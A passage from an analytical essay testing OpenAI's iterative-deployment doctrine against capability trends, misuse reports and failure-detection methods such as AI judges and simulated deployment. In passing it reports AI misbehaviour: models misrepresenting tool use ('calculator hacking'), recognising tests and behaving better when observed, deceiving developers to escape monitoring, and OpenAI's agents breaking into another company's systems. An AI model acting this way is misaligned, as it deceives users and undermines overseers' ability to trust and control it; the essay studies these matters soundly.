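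2. *A population of cases.* OpenAI wrote of "deployment challenges", which could include anything from a biased answer to mass unemployment. If the company chooses the examples, it may choose its successes. A better population would be every failure of a released OpenAI model that contributed to serious injury, crime or financial loss, whoever reported it.
3. *A deadline.* Without one, a supporter can always reply that the loop will close eventually. Observers might take the failures that first occur in 2027 and count the results at the end of 2028. They would need to repeat the count later, because failures that nobody has found by then are missing from it, which makes the developer look better.
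4. *A threshold.* The *release interval*, the time between one major model and the developer's next, is a natural yardstick, since a lesson that arrives after the next model is out comes too late for that model's release. The prediction could be that OpenAI recognises and fixes at least 80% of the failures before its next major release.
5. *A rival view.* The sceptic might also expect 80% for minor failures, but less than half for serious ones.

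The completed prediction is that, before its next major release, OpenAI will recognise and fix at least 80% of the serious failures that first occur in its released models in 2027. The figures are illustrative. OpenAI has not endorsed them, and its own sentence indicates the quantity only vaguely.

Adding so much makes a failed prediction weaker evidence against the doctrine. OpenAI could fairly reply that it never promised 80%, and as the philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out, a failed test may discredit an added assumption and not the theory. The company could remove this excuse by publishing its own figures in advance.

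Editing can also make a text harder to test. Soares thought Altman had reworded parts of the 2023 draft "so as to admit more models", meaning more views of how AI might develop. That made the statement acceptable to more readers, but broader wording rules out fewer possible futures. Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule some outcomes out.

The requirement people most easily forget is a rival view to compare the doctrine against. Majone, drawing on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, noted that almost every theory has some evidence against it, so it is more useful to ask whether a theory does better than its competitors. An observation that OpenAI's supporters expected is weak support for the doctrine if the sceptics expected it too.

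### How much one observation teaches

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours one view over another. It is the probability of the observation if one view is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the doctrine is true) ÷ P(observation, if the sceptic is right)

A ratio above 1 favours the doctrine, and one below 1 favours the sceptic. To update a belief, a person multiplies their prior odds by the ratio.

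The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a minor failure occurs and OpenAI fixes it within a week. The probability of this might be 0.9 if the doctrine is right and 0.8 if the sceptical view is right, a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125. Someone who started with 50% confidence in the doctrine would move to about 53%.

Suppose that a serious harm occurs, and outsiders find it only after months. If the probability of that is 0.1 under the doctrine and 0.4 under the sceptical view, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, and the same person's confidence in the doctrine would drop from 50% to 20%. Twelve quick fixes of minor failures, each with a ratio of 1.125, would be needed to outweigh this one case, since 1.125 to the twelfth power is about 4.1. This assumes the fixes are independent, and a dozen fixes by one team to variants of the same problem would be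 weaker evidence.

Serious failures can also be evidence for the doctrine. With the same numbers, the probability that a serious harm comes to light in some better way is 0.9 under the doctrine and 0.6 under the sceptical view, a ratio of 1.5. Four such cases would outweigh the bad one. A company that wants to persuade sceptics should therefore publish how it handled its worst failures, because a long list of small repairs will barely change their minds.

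People who start far apart also stay apart when the evidence is weak, because it gives neither side much reason to change its mind. After the quick fix, a supporter's confidence in the doctrine would rise from 90% to 91%, and a doubter's from 10% to 11%.

### ChatGPT as a "Rorschach test"

OpenAI described such a case in its 2025 text, where it called the release of ChatGPT "a Rorschach test for many in the field". It wrote that those who expected AI progress to come in jumps saw the release as bad for safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw it as an opportunity to learn. If that is right, what people observed fitted both views about equally well, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. The episode then gives no support to the doctrine, although OpenAI mentioned it while explaining why it had adopted iterative deployment.

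Mowshowitz disputed this account of the disagreement. In his view, ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of interest in AI and spending on it, brought OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. These effects have little to do with whether progress is continuous, so a person can expect small steps and still think the release did harm. His objection raises narrower questions that the release could have provided evidence on, such as how many serious failures users found that OpenAI's tests had missed, and how much sooner competitors built stronger models because of the release.

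In July 2026, OpenAI claimed that trouble with an internal model supported iterative deployment. The company had noticed the problem during limited use, paused the model, and added safeguards before restoring access. Sceptics of the doctrine also expect developers to fix the failures they notice, so the episode favours the doctrine only to the extent that the failure was serious or hard to see.

### Five predictions to test

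The doctrine's premises lead to five predictions, and the sceptic expects a different outcome for each. One of these, about stopping, comes from OpenAI's promise to change its plans. Mowshowitz wrote that iterative deployment can be great "if and only if" a developer uses it partly to work out when to stop.

| Prediction | Expected under the doctrine | Expected by the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Each major model is close enough to the last for its lessons to help | Some models bring abilities or failures that earlier safeguards cannot handle |
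| Early detection | Severe failures come to light soon, after milder versions of them | Outsiders find severe failures late, or nobody finds them |
| Fast and lasting correction | Fixes reach all users before the next major release, and the failures do not return | Developers fix mild failures quickly, but severe ones persist or come back in new forms |
| Timely adaptation | Laws, institutions and habits adjust before stronger models make the changes outdated | Society responds only to visible harms, several models too late |
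| A working decision to stop | OpenAI halts or restricts deployment before a serious harm | Competition keeps releases going until after the harm |

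## The assumption that capability grows in small steps

The doctrine depends on each system being only a small step beyond the last. In 2025 OpenAI said it was operating in a "continuous world" rather than a "discontinuous world" in which AGI arrives as a sudden jump. It said models "have been growing in usefulness steadily", and considered this good for safety.

The *continuity assumption* is the premise that AI capability grows in steps small enough for lessons from one system to help with the next. It combines three properties: growth is continuous, with no jumps; it is slow enough for people to react; and successive systems are similar enough in kind that lessons from the old one still apply to the new one. The doctrine needs all three to a fair degree, but steady growth in usefulness is evidence mainly that there are no jumps.

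### How the three properties come apart

Suppose the length of task that AI models can handle doubles steadily every four months. A team starts designing a safety test when models can handle two-hour tasks, and needs a year to finish it. By then models can handle sixteen-hour tasks, and the test covers only the shorter tasks that earlier models could handle. The test is out of date even though each model was only a small step beyond the one before.

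A jump can also leave plenty of time to prepare. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right overnight in 1967, after preparing for about four years.

Growth that is both smooth and slow can still make old lessons useless. A child grows only a few millimetres a month, but one day can reach the back of the counter, and keeping hot pans there no longer works. Similarly, an AI model that gradually gets better at telling tests from real use could reach a point where its good behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

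OpenAI has conceded some of this. In 2023, it wrote that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even if the transition started slowly, the company expected it to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". Its 2025 caveat that earlier lessons are "not definitive" also covers changes in kind, such as new training methods. The same text described models that reason step by step before answering as a "new paradigm", so the caveat applied to the models OpenAI was releasing at the time. The company added that it was open to being wrong about how progress would unfold.

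### A step too large to learn from

If the continuity assumption is right, each new leading model should score close to the trend set by earlier models, and new kinds of failure should appear in a mild form before a severe one.

Model scores scatter around any trend, so a small departure is weak evidence against the assumption. A departure should count against it if the model scores above a range that forecasters published before its release, and the excess equals at least a year of progress at the current rate. The one-year threshold is a judgement based on how often new records are set. In the year to June 2026, eight models in turn set a new record on one widely used index of capability, so a model that arrived a year early would skip about eight chances to learn.

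A single failure could be enough evidence against the assumption if it was severe and no earlier model had shown a milder version. But a determined supporter could nearly always find something afterward that resembled a precursor, so the test is fair only if someone writes down beforehand what the milder version would look like.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

That index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. According to the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, each model's score uses results from at least four of more than three dozen benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

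Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI placed the break in April 2024 and estimated the rates at about 15 and 8 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. On three measures, the best fit was two separate lines, with a one-off jump from non-reasoning to reasoning models and growth two to three times faster afterwards. These three measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. The fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration. Six months after its own models had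 brought this break, OpenAI wrote that models had grown "steadily".

Epoch also published the score its trend predicts for each date, with a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score nine times out of ten. The table compares three models with those figures. It compares o1 with the older trend for models without reasoning, and the other two with the trend for reasoning models.

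| Model | Release | Predicted score | 90% range | Actual score | Time ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 134.3 | 129.0 to 139.2 | 142.7 | 16 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 | 166 | Under 1 month |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 167.9 | 164.4 to 173.9 | 174 | 5 months |

The reasoning model o1 was well outside the range and more than a year early. It doesn't strictly meet the first condition, because Epoch calculated the older trend afterwards and used some models released after o1, but it is the closest thing in this record to a step that was too large. On Epoch's newer trend, which begins with the first reasoning models, o1 is less than two points above the line. Starting a new trend where a jump happened can make the jump disappear, so the forecast has to be made beforehand.

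The other two rows are real forecasts, since Epoch used data from 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's rollout began. Astra's score of 166, which Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, is almost exactly on the trend line. Fable 5.2 is at the very top of its range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called its jump in score notable but "just one data point". They also gave Astra's score as 169, after a change of method that moved scores by about a point on average, so differences of two or three points mean little. Fable 5.2 is five months ahead of trend, well short of a year. If the next few records are equally far ahead, growth has probably sped up again.

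Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raised a deeper objection to all such comparisons. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has a scale on which one point always means the same gain in AI capability. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 also led a second index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, which supports its rank but does not show whether it was a large step. Lewis's objection equally weakens claims of sudden leaps and OpenAI's claim of steady growth.

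### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time, which is easier to interpret. It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

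METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. That is at least a 274-fold increase, or about eight doublings in three years, one every four and a half months. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, so the Mythos figure is a minimum and does not establish whether that model was on the trend or far above it.

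Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in capability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. About three of the eight doublings fall in the easier range. A steady doubling time across both ranges would hide faster progress in the later one.

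In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially while models remained weaker at work requiring judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The trends therefore describe progress on easily checked work much better than progress on other work.

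### Why a smooth average can hide a jump

Single abilities can improve far more abruptly than the ECI. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI score was 0.5% at launch in March 2026. It measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for Astra in early September. The Astra figure comes from the foundation's standard setup, which it treats as the fair comparison. With OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working memory, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. Between early March and September, the best ECI score rose from 158.6 to 166, close to its usual pace.

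Part of the explanation is the shape of the relation between ability and success. For a mathematics index built in a similar way to the ECI, Epoch used this formula:

P(correct answer) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ converts a number into a probability along an S-shaped curve. If a = 0.5, a model 6 points below the question's difficulty answers correctly about 5% of the time, and a model 6 points above it does so about 95% of the time. At 14 points a year, models go from near-certain failure to near-certain success in ten months, even though their ability grows at a constant rate.

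Tasks with many steps exaggerate this. If a game needs ten correct moves in a row, and a model gets each one right 59% of the time, it wins about 0.5% of games. At 95% per move it wins 60%.

An index combines dozens of tests of different difficulty. Scores on each test rise steeply, but at different times, so the total rises smoothly. Developers also improve some skills faster than others. Lee put Astra at a record 170 in mathematics but at 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

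This matters for safety because the danger may come from one ability and not from the average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that two models released that year had exceeded the trend on its hacking tasks. Astra is a clearer case. It was within a point of Epoch's forecast, so a developer who watched only the index would have seen no reason to tighten security. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company moved Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have "critical" cyber capabilities.

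OpenAI's own perplexity figures raise a similar problem. The company published how well its models, after their initial training, predict text they have not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on this measure, while GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2. Yet the ECI puts GPT-5.2 about 27 points above GPT-4. He attributed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to later training and the shift to reasoning. The apparently steady rise thus came partly from one method replacing another, and OpenAI itself cautions that lessons may not carry over such a change. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects the shape of the perplexity graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test with.

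Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on the perplexity scale. If he is right, a developer could accurately forecast the next model's perplexity and still not know what new capabilities it would have.

### Less time for each step

The evidence from 2026 counts most strongly against the idea that growth is slow. From August to October, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including results from models not yet released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarised METR's conclusion that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

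Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also concedes that its calculation relies on easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the popular benchmark charts imply, and improving more slowly. OpenAI's figures are mixed. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. But success was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Real work is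 harder than benchmarks, as Naam holds, but a doubling in seven months is still fast for anyone who has to design safeguards.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz observed that public models alone could suggest a single upward step at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it, rather than acceleration. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. A single step would conflict with OpenAI's assumption that capability grows without jumps, and acceleration would conflict with its assumption that growth is slow enough to react to.

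OpenAI no longer writes as if it has plenty of time. In September 2026 it said it "cannot assume" that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace with capability, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies the same week to slow down voluntarily. A slowdown would help people keep up, but a badly designed one could itself cause a sudden jump in capability. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* warns that a ban on large training runs would enlarge the compute overhang.

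### Mowshowitz on phase changes

Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's contrast between two worlds soon after the company published it in 2025. He agreed that AI would not go instantly from barely useful to self-improving. But he argued that there can still be "phase changes" between one model and the next, after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. He named GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and OpenAI's research agent Deep Research as plausible examples.

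He expects the most important ones to come later. A gain in capability might both defeat a safety method and make its failure far more dangerous. Another might come when AI can do a job without any human help. If one person still has to approve each step, the process can go no faster than that person, so replacing them changes much more than replacing all the others did. He also argued that people who wait to see the effects of exponential growth before responding will always respond too late.

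The best reply is that the doctrine can still work if capability jumps, as long as developers and the public can cope with the jumps. All the changes on his list happened, and none caused a catastrophe. Holding models back would also have made the jumps larger for everyone outside the company. Going straight from GPT-4 to Astra would have meant a 40-point jump on Epoch's index for the public, instead of more than a dozen smaller steps. Mowshowitz accepts part of this. He supports iterative deployment "at the current margins", with proper precautions, and thinks its purpose is to test a model while the developer can still turn it off.

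The reply is convincing about the past. But it replaces the claim that the steps are small with the claim that large steps are tolerable, and OpenAI expects mistakes to become less tolerable as AI grows more powerful. The reply also works better for the public than for the developer, who faces the whole jump in capability as soon as training ends, before any user can find a problem.

Much of the disagreement is about whether successive models are similar in kind, which capability scores don't measure. A developer could test this directly by running the previous model's safeguards, unchanged, on each new model and publishing how many fail. Mowshowitz's worry would be much weaker if nearly all the safeguards still worked after a change as large as the arrival of o1. But if many failed on a model whose capability scores were exactly on trend, a smooth trend would give little reason to expect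 safeguards to keep working.

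## Whether failures of released models come to light early

The prediction that failures come to light early contains three claims of increasing strength. The *discovery* prediction is that using a released model reveals failures that tests missed. The *small-scale* prediction is that use reveals these failures while access is still limited. The *before-harm* prediction is that use reveals them before they do serious harm.

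OpenAI states the discovery prediction openly. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) repeated the company's claim that there are limits to what it can learn in the lab, and added that unknown failures inevitably arise only in the full range of real use. The small-scale prediction is implicit in the 2022 retrospective, which said OpenAI's approach let it learn "at small scale" and apply the lessons before larger launches. OpenAI has not promised that failures will come to light before they cause serious harm, but the doctrine depends on this, because lessons learned from a catastrophe come too late to prevent it.

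Limiting access to a new model doesn't guarantee that people will discover a fault before it causes harm. A fault could seriously injure one of the first hundred users, or it could go unnoticed until the model has a hundred million users and still be found before it hurts anyone. Starting small is useful mainly because it limits how many people a failure can reach.

### How many uses it takes to see a rare failure

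If a failure occurs at rate p per use, the chance that it occurs at least once in n uses is

P(at least one occurrence) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n uses go well. The table gives the result for three failure rates and three amounts of use.

| Failure rate | 10,000 uses | 1 million uses | 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
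| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 10% | Over 99.9% |

A pilot of 10,000 uses will almost certainly show a failure that happens once in 1,000 uses, but probably miss one that happens once in 100,000. A million uses will almost certainly produce the rarer failure, about ten times on average.

Someone also has to recognise the failure. If people recognise only one occurrence in a hundred, the rate of recognised failures is a hundredth of p, and the relevant figure is one row down in the table. The chance of recognising the one-in-100,000 failure within a million uses drops from near certainty to about 10%. For a 95% chance of recognising it at least once, the developer would need about 30 million uses, and the failure would happen about 300 times over those uses.

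If people recognise a failure only once in every hundred times it happens, it will happen a hundred times on average before anyone recognises it, however rare it is. The average is the same in a small pilot, but the failures take longer to accumulate, and the pilot may end before anyone notices one.

Small pilots catch common failures, but catching rare ones early takes a wide release. Wide release also means that a failure happens more times before it is recognized. In a product with 100 million uses a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses happens 1,000 times a day, or 7,000 times if recognition takes a week. In a pilot with 10,000 uses a day, the same failure would happen about once every ten days.

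The formula assumes that all uses are independent and equally risky, which is often untrue of pilots. A developer that vets its first customers will see little misuse, because scammers rarely apply for access. Harms that build up over months of conversation cannot appear in a two-week trial. But pilots can detect failures better than the formula predicts if the developer recruits testers who try hard to make the model fail, though these testers will mostly find the kinds of failure they are looking for.

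### What OpenAI had learned by 2022

OpenAI's first two years of selling access to GPT-3 support the discovery prediction well. The company stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing the model, often in ways other than those it had feared. It also found that standard academic tests often did not reflect the risks it saw in practice.

OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs as a safeguard, because earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot of long-form writing with a few customers and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content might be the greater risk. The result is also good evidence for the small-scale prediction, since a small pilot was enough to correct a mistaken assumption about a common kind of use.

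The evidence on harm is much weaker. OpenAI did not report how long the hundreds of actors had been active before it stopped them, or what damage they did. Its examples, such as spam for dubious medical products, are unpleasant but not catastrophic. The company also asked what kinds of incidents it might "still be failing to detect and anticipate", and said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

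### Influence operations and scams since 2024

Since February 2024, OpenAI has regularly published case studies of people misusing its models. According to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025 and had mostly seen attackers use AI to do familiar things faster.

Several of the 2026 cases had little effect on the public. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that wrote social media posts about electricity prices and American tariffs. Hardly anyone responded to the posts. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to rate how far an influence operation spreads. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described another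 operation that seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

The two campaigns that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October went further. One, from Russia, ran a fake think tank in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know who they worked for. Its operators also said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. According to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Polish member of the European Parliament responded publicly to news of one such event. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the second-highest level and the highest it had given so far.

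The other campaign, from Iran, used ChatGPT to polish articles by seven invented journalists and pitch them to real news outlets. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reported that about a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. If the operators used ChatGPT from the start, they may have had up to fifteen months before OpenAI banned them, though OpenAI may have noticed the accounts earlier and watched them before acting. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra during those months.

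These two cases count weakly against the prediction that failures come to light before they cause harm. The campaigns had already reached the press and politicians by the time OpenAI announced the bans, but the harm was far from catastrophic. Late detection may explain the campaigns' impact, since a campaign that runs longer has more time to gain an audience, so the cases don't show that serious misuse is harder to detect.

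The cases also show how much detection can depend on luck and on other companies. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and Darren Linvill of Clemson University told KIOS that this shortcut helped get them caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) acknowledges that the company began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may also use different AI models at different stages of their work, in which case no single developer sees the whole operation.

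### Recognising more of the failures that occur

A developer can find rare failures sooner, without adding users, by detecting a larger share of them. OpenAI has tried to do this with AI "judges" that search past conversations for those in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Sheahan found that such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The judges also found some failures that users seemed not to have noticed.

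In one case, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code, lost their data and complained. This method finds failures through their effects on people, so it can support the prediction that failures will be discovered, but it does little to support the prediction that they will be discovered before they cause harm when the first occurrence is already serious.

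More capable models are better at auditing conversations. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 found more real problems with fewer false alarms than o3, which did better than o1. Sheahan concluded that even o1, released about a year earlier, had not been capable enough for this kind of auditing. So for ChatGPT's first two years, no model was good enough to audit its conversations this way, and OpenAI's record from that time probably misses more of the subtle failures than its recent record does.

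### Replaying old conversations before release

A developer can also learn from many uses without exposing anyone to the new model. OpenAI outlined a way to do this on its alignment blog in late 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported a full trial in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the final answer, and had the unreleased model write a new one. AI graders counted how often the new answers misbehaved in known ways, and a separate audit looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. Once the model was public, the same graders assessed its real conversations, so the researchers could compare the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual ones.

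The trial covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, but used a method they had improved after the model's release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares simulated deployment with the company's usual tests, which are built from prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 comparable cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 and the usual tests in 7. The simulation's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

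The researchers had registered in advance the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat a simple guess that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last. The GPT-5.4 data did not support it, partly because many rates had barely changed. The simulation also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to remove, and much less to changes in what users asked.

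Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and it was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations across these releases. When they later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, they found the problem, so OpenAI could have caught it before the actual release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about.

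Replaying also gets around the problem that models can often recognise ordinary tests and may behave better as a result. When asked to sort transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. Work by AI agents is harder to replay, because an agent may call its tools hundreds of times in one task, and the responses depend on files and websites that have since changed. The researchers had another model imitate the tools, using the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time and records of past responses. When a model then tried to tell real runs from imitated ones, it picked the imitation as real 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

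The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. More replays have limited value because, as the table above shows, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them. The trial also left out business customers, outside programmers using the API and conversations with attached files. It used only conversations from people who let OpenAI learn from their data, which someone planning a crime has good reason to refuse. OpenAI accepts that developers still need testers who search deliberately for rare and severe failures.

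This research draws on people's use of earlier models, and its successes support the doctrine because they are some of the best evidence that lessons carry over from one system to the next. But as these forecasts improve, releasing a model will reveal fewer common failures that tests missed. That would be good for safety but would weaken one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing each new model.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 while using OpenAI's models. In the main trial, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were much worse for failures connected with agents, which are rare in that data.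 So a company that developed its models in private could learn something about ordinary chat failures from other companies' releases, but probably little about agent failures.

### What a developer's own record leaves out

The number of failures a developer finds is the number that occurred multiplied by the share it recognised. A hundred known cases could mean that 110 occurred and the developer found nearly all of them, or that 10,000 occurred and it found 1%. The developer cannot tell which from its own list, because the list omits the cases it missed. OpenAI's misuse reports are also limited as evidence because the company chooses which cases to publish and often gives no totals. For example, CNA noted that OpenAI did not say how many accounts were involved in the October 2026 campaigns.

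OpenAI measured how many known problems its AI judges caught, using conversations that human experts had labelled. This shows how well the judges find failures that experts already recognise, but the doctrine is mainly about failures nobody foresaw.

A second list of failures, compiled independently, makes it possible to estimate how many are on neither list. Ecologists use this method to count animals. Suppose OpenAI finds 80 serious failures in a year, outside investigators find 50, and 20 are on both lists. OpenAI has found 20 of the outsiders' 50, or 40%. If it found the same share of all failures, its 80 cases are 40% of a total of 200. The two lists together contain 110, so about 90 failures are on neither. The real number would probably be higher, because conspicuous failures tend to end up on both lists, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

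### Incident reports required by law

California now requires a record of this kind, but only for extreme cases. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

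The definition is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by tampering with a model's weights, stealing them or losing control of a model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage in certain ways. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The definition would not cover the influence operations that OpenAI reported in 2026, calculator hacking or, in most cases, a chatbot that flatters its users or makes a person's distress worse. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not even cover the break-in at another company by OpenAI's agents in July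 2026.

Within those limits, the reports could provide the detection times that the doctrine's critics and defenders lack. Each report must give the date of the incident, and the developer must file it within 15 days of discovery, so officials can work out to within about two weeks how long the failure went unnoticed. The public can't, because the law exempts the reports from California's public records act. In August 2026 the Cal OES web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, offered a portal for confidential reports but didn't give the number received. Starting in 2027, Cal OES, the state's emergency office, must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals. These would not show how quickly developers noticed the incidents unless the office adds the delays.

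The public record of incidents may grow. OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general has also subpoenaed the company over a series of incidents. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over documents it would not choose to publish.

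The EU AI Act has a lower reporting threshold. It requires developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident can be one person's death or serious harm to one person's health, so the European reports could include harm to individual chatbot users that California's would leave out. These reports also go to officials and not to the public, but the AI Office could compare them with a developer's own list and publish an estimate of how many serious failures the developer had missed, without identifying anyone harmed.

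## Whether failures are corrected quickly and for good

Finding a failure does users little good until someone fixes it. Three conditions would make the "tight feedback loop" that OpenAI relied on checkable.

1. *Speed.* Detection time plus correction time is shorter than the release interval.
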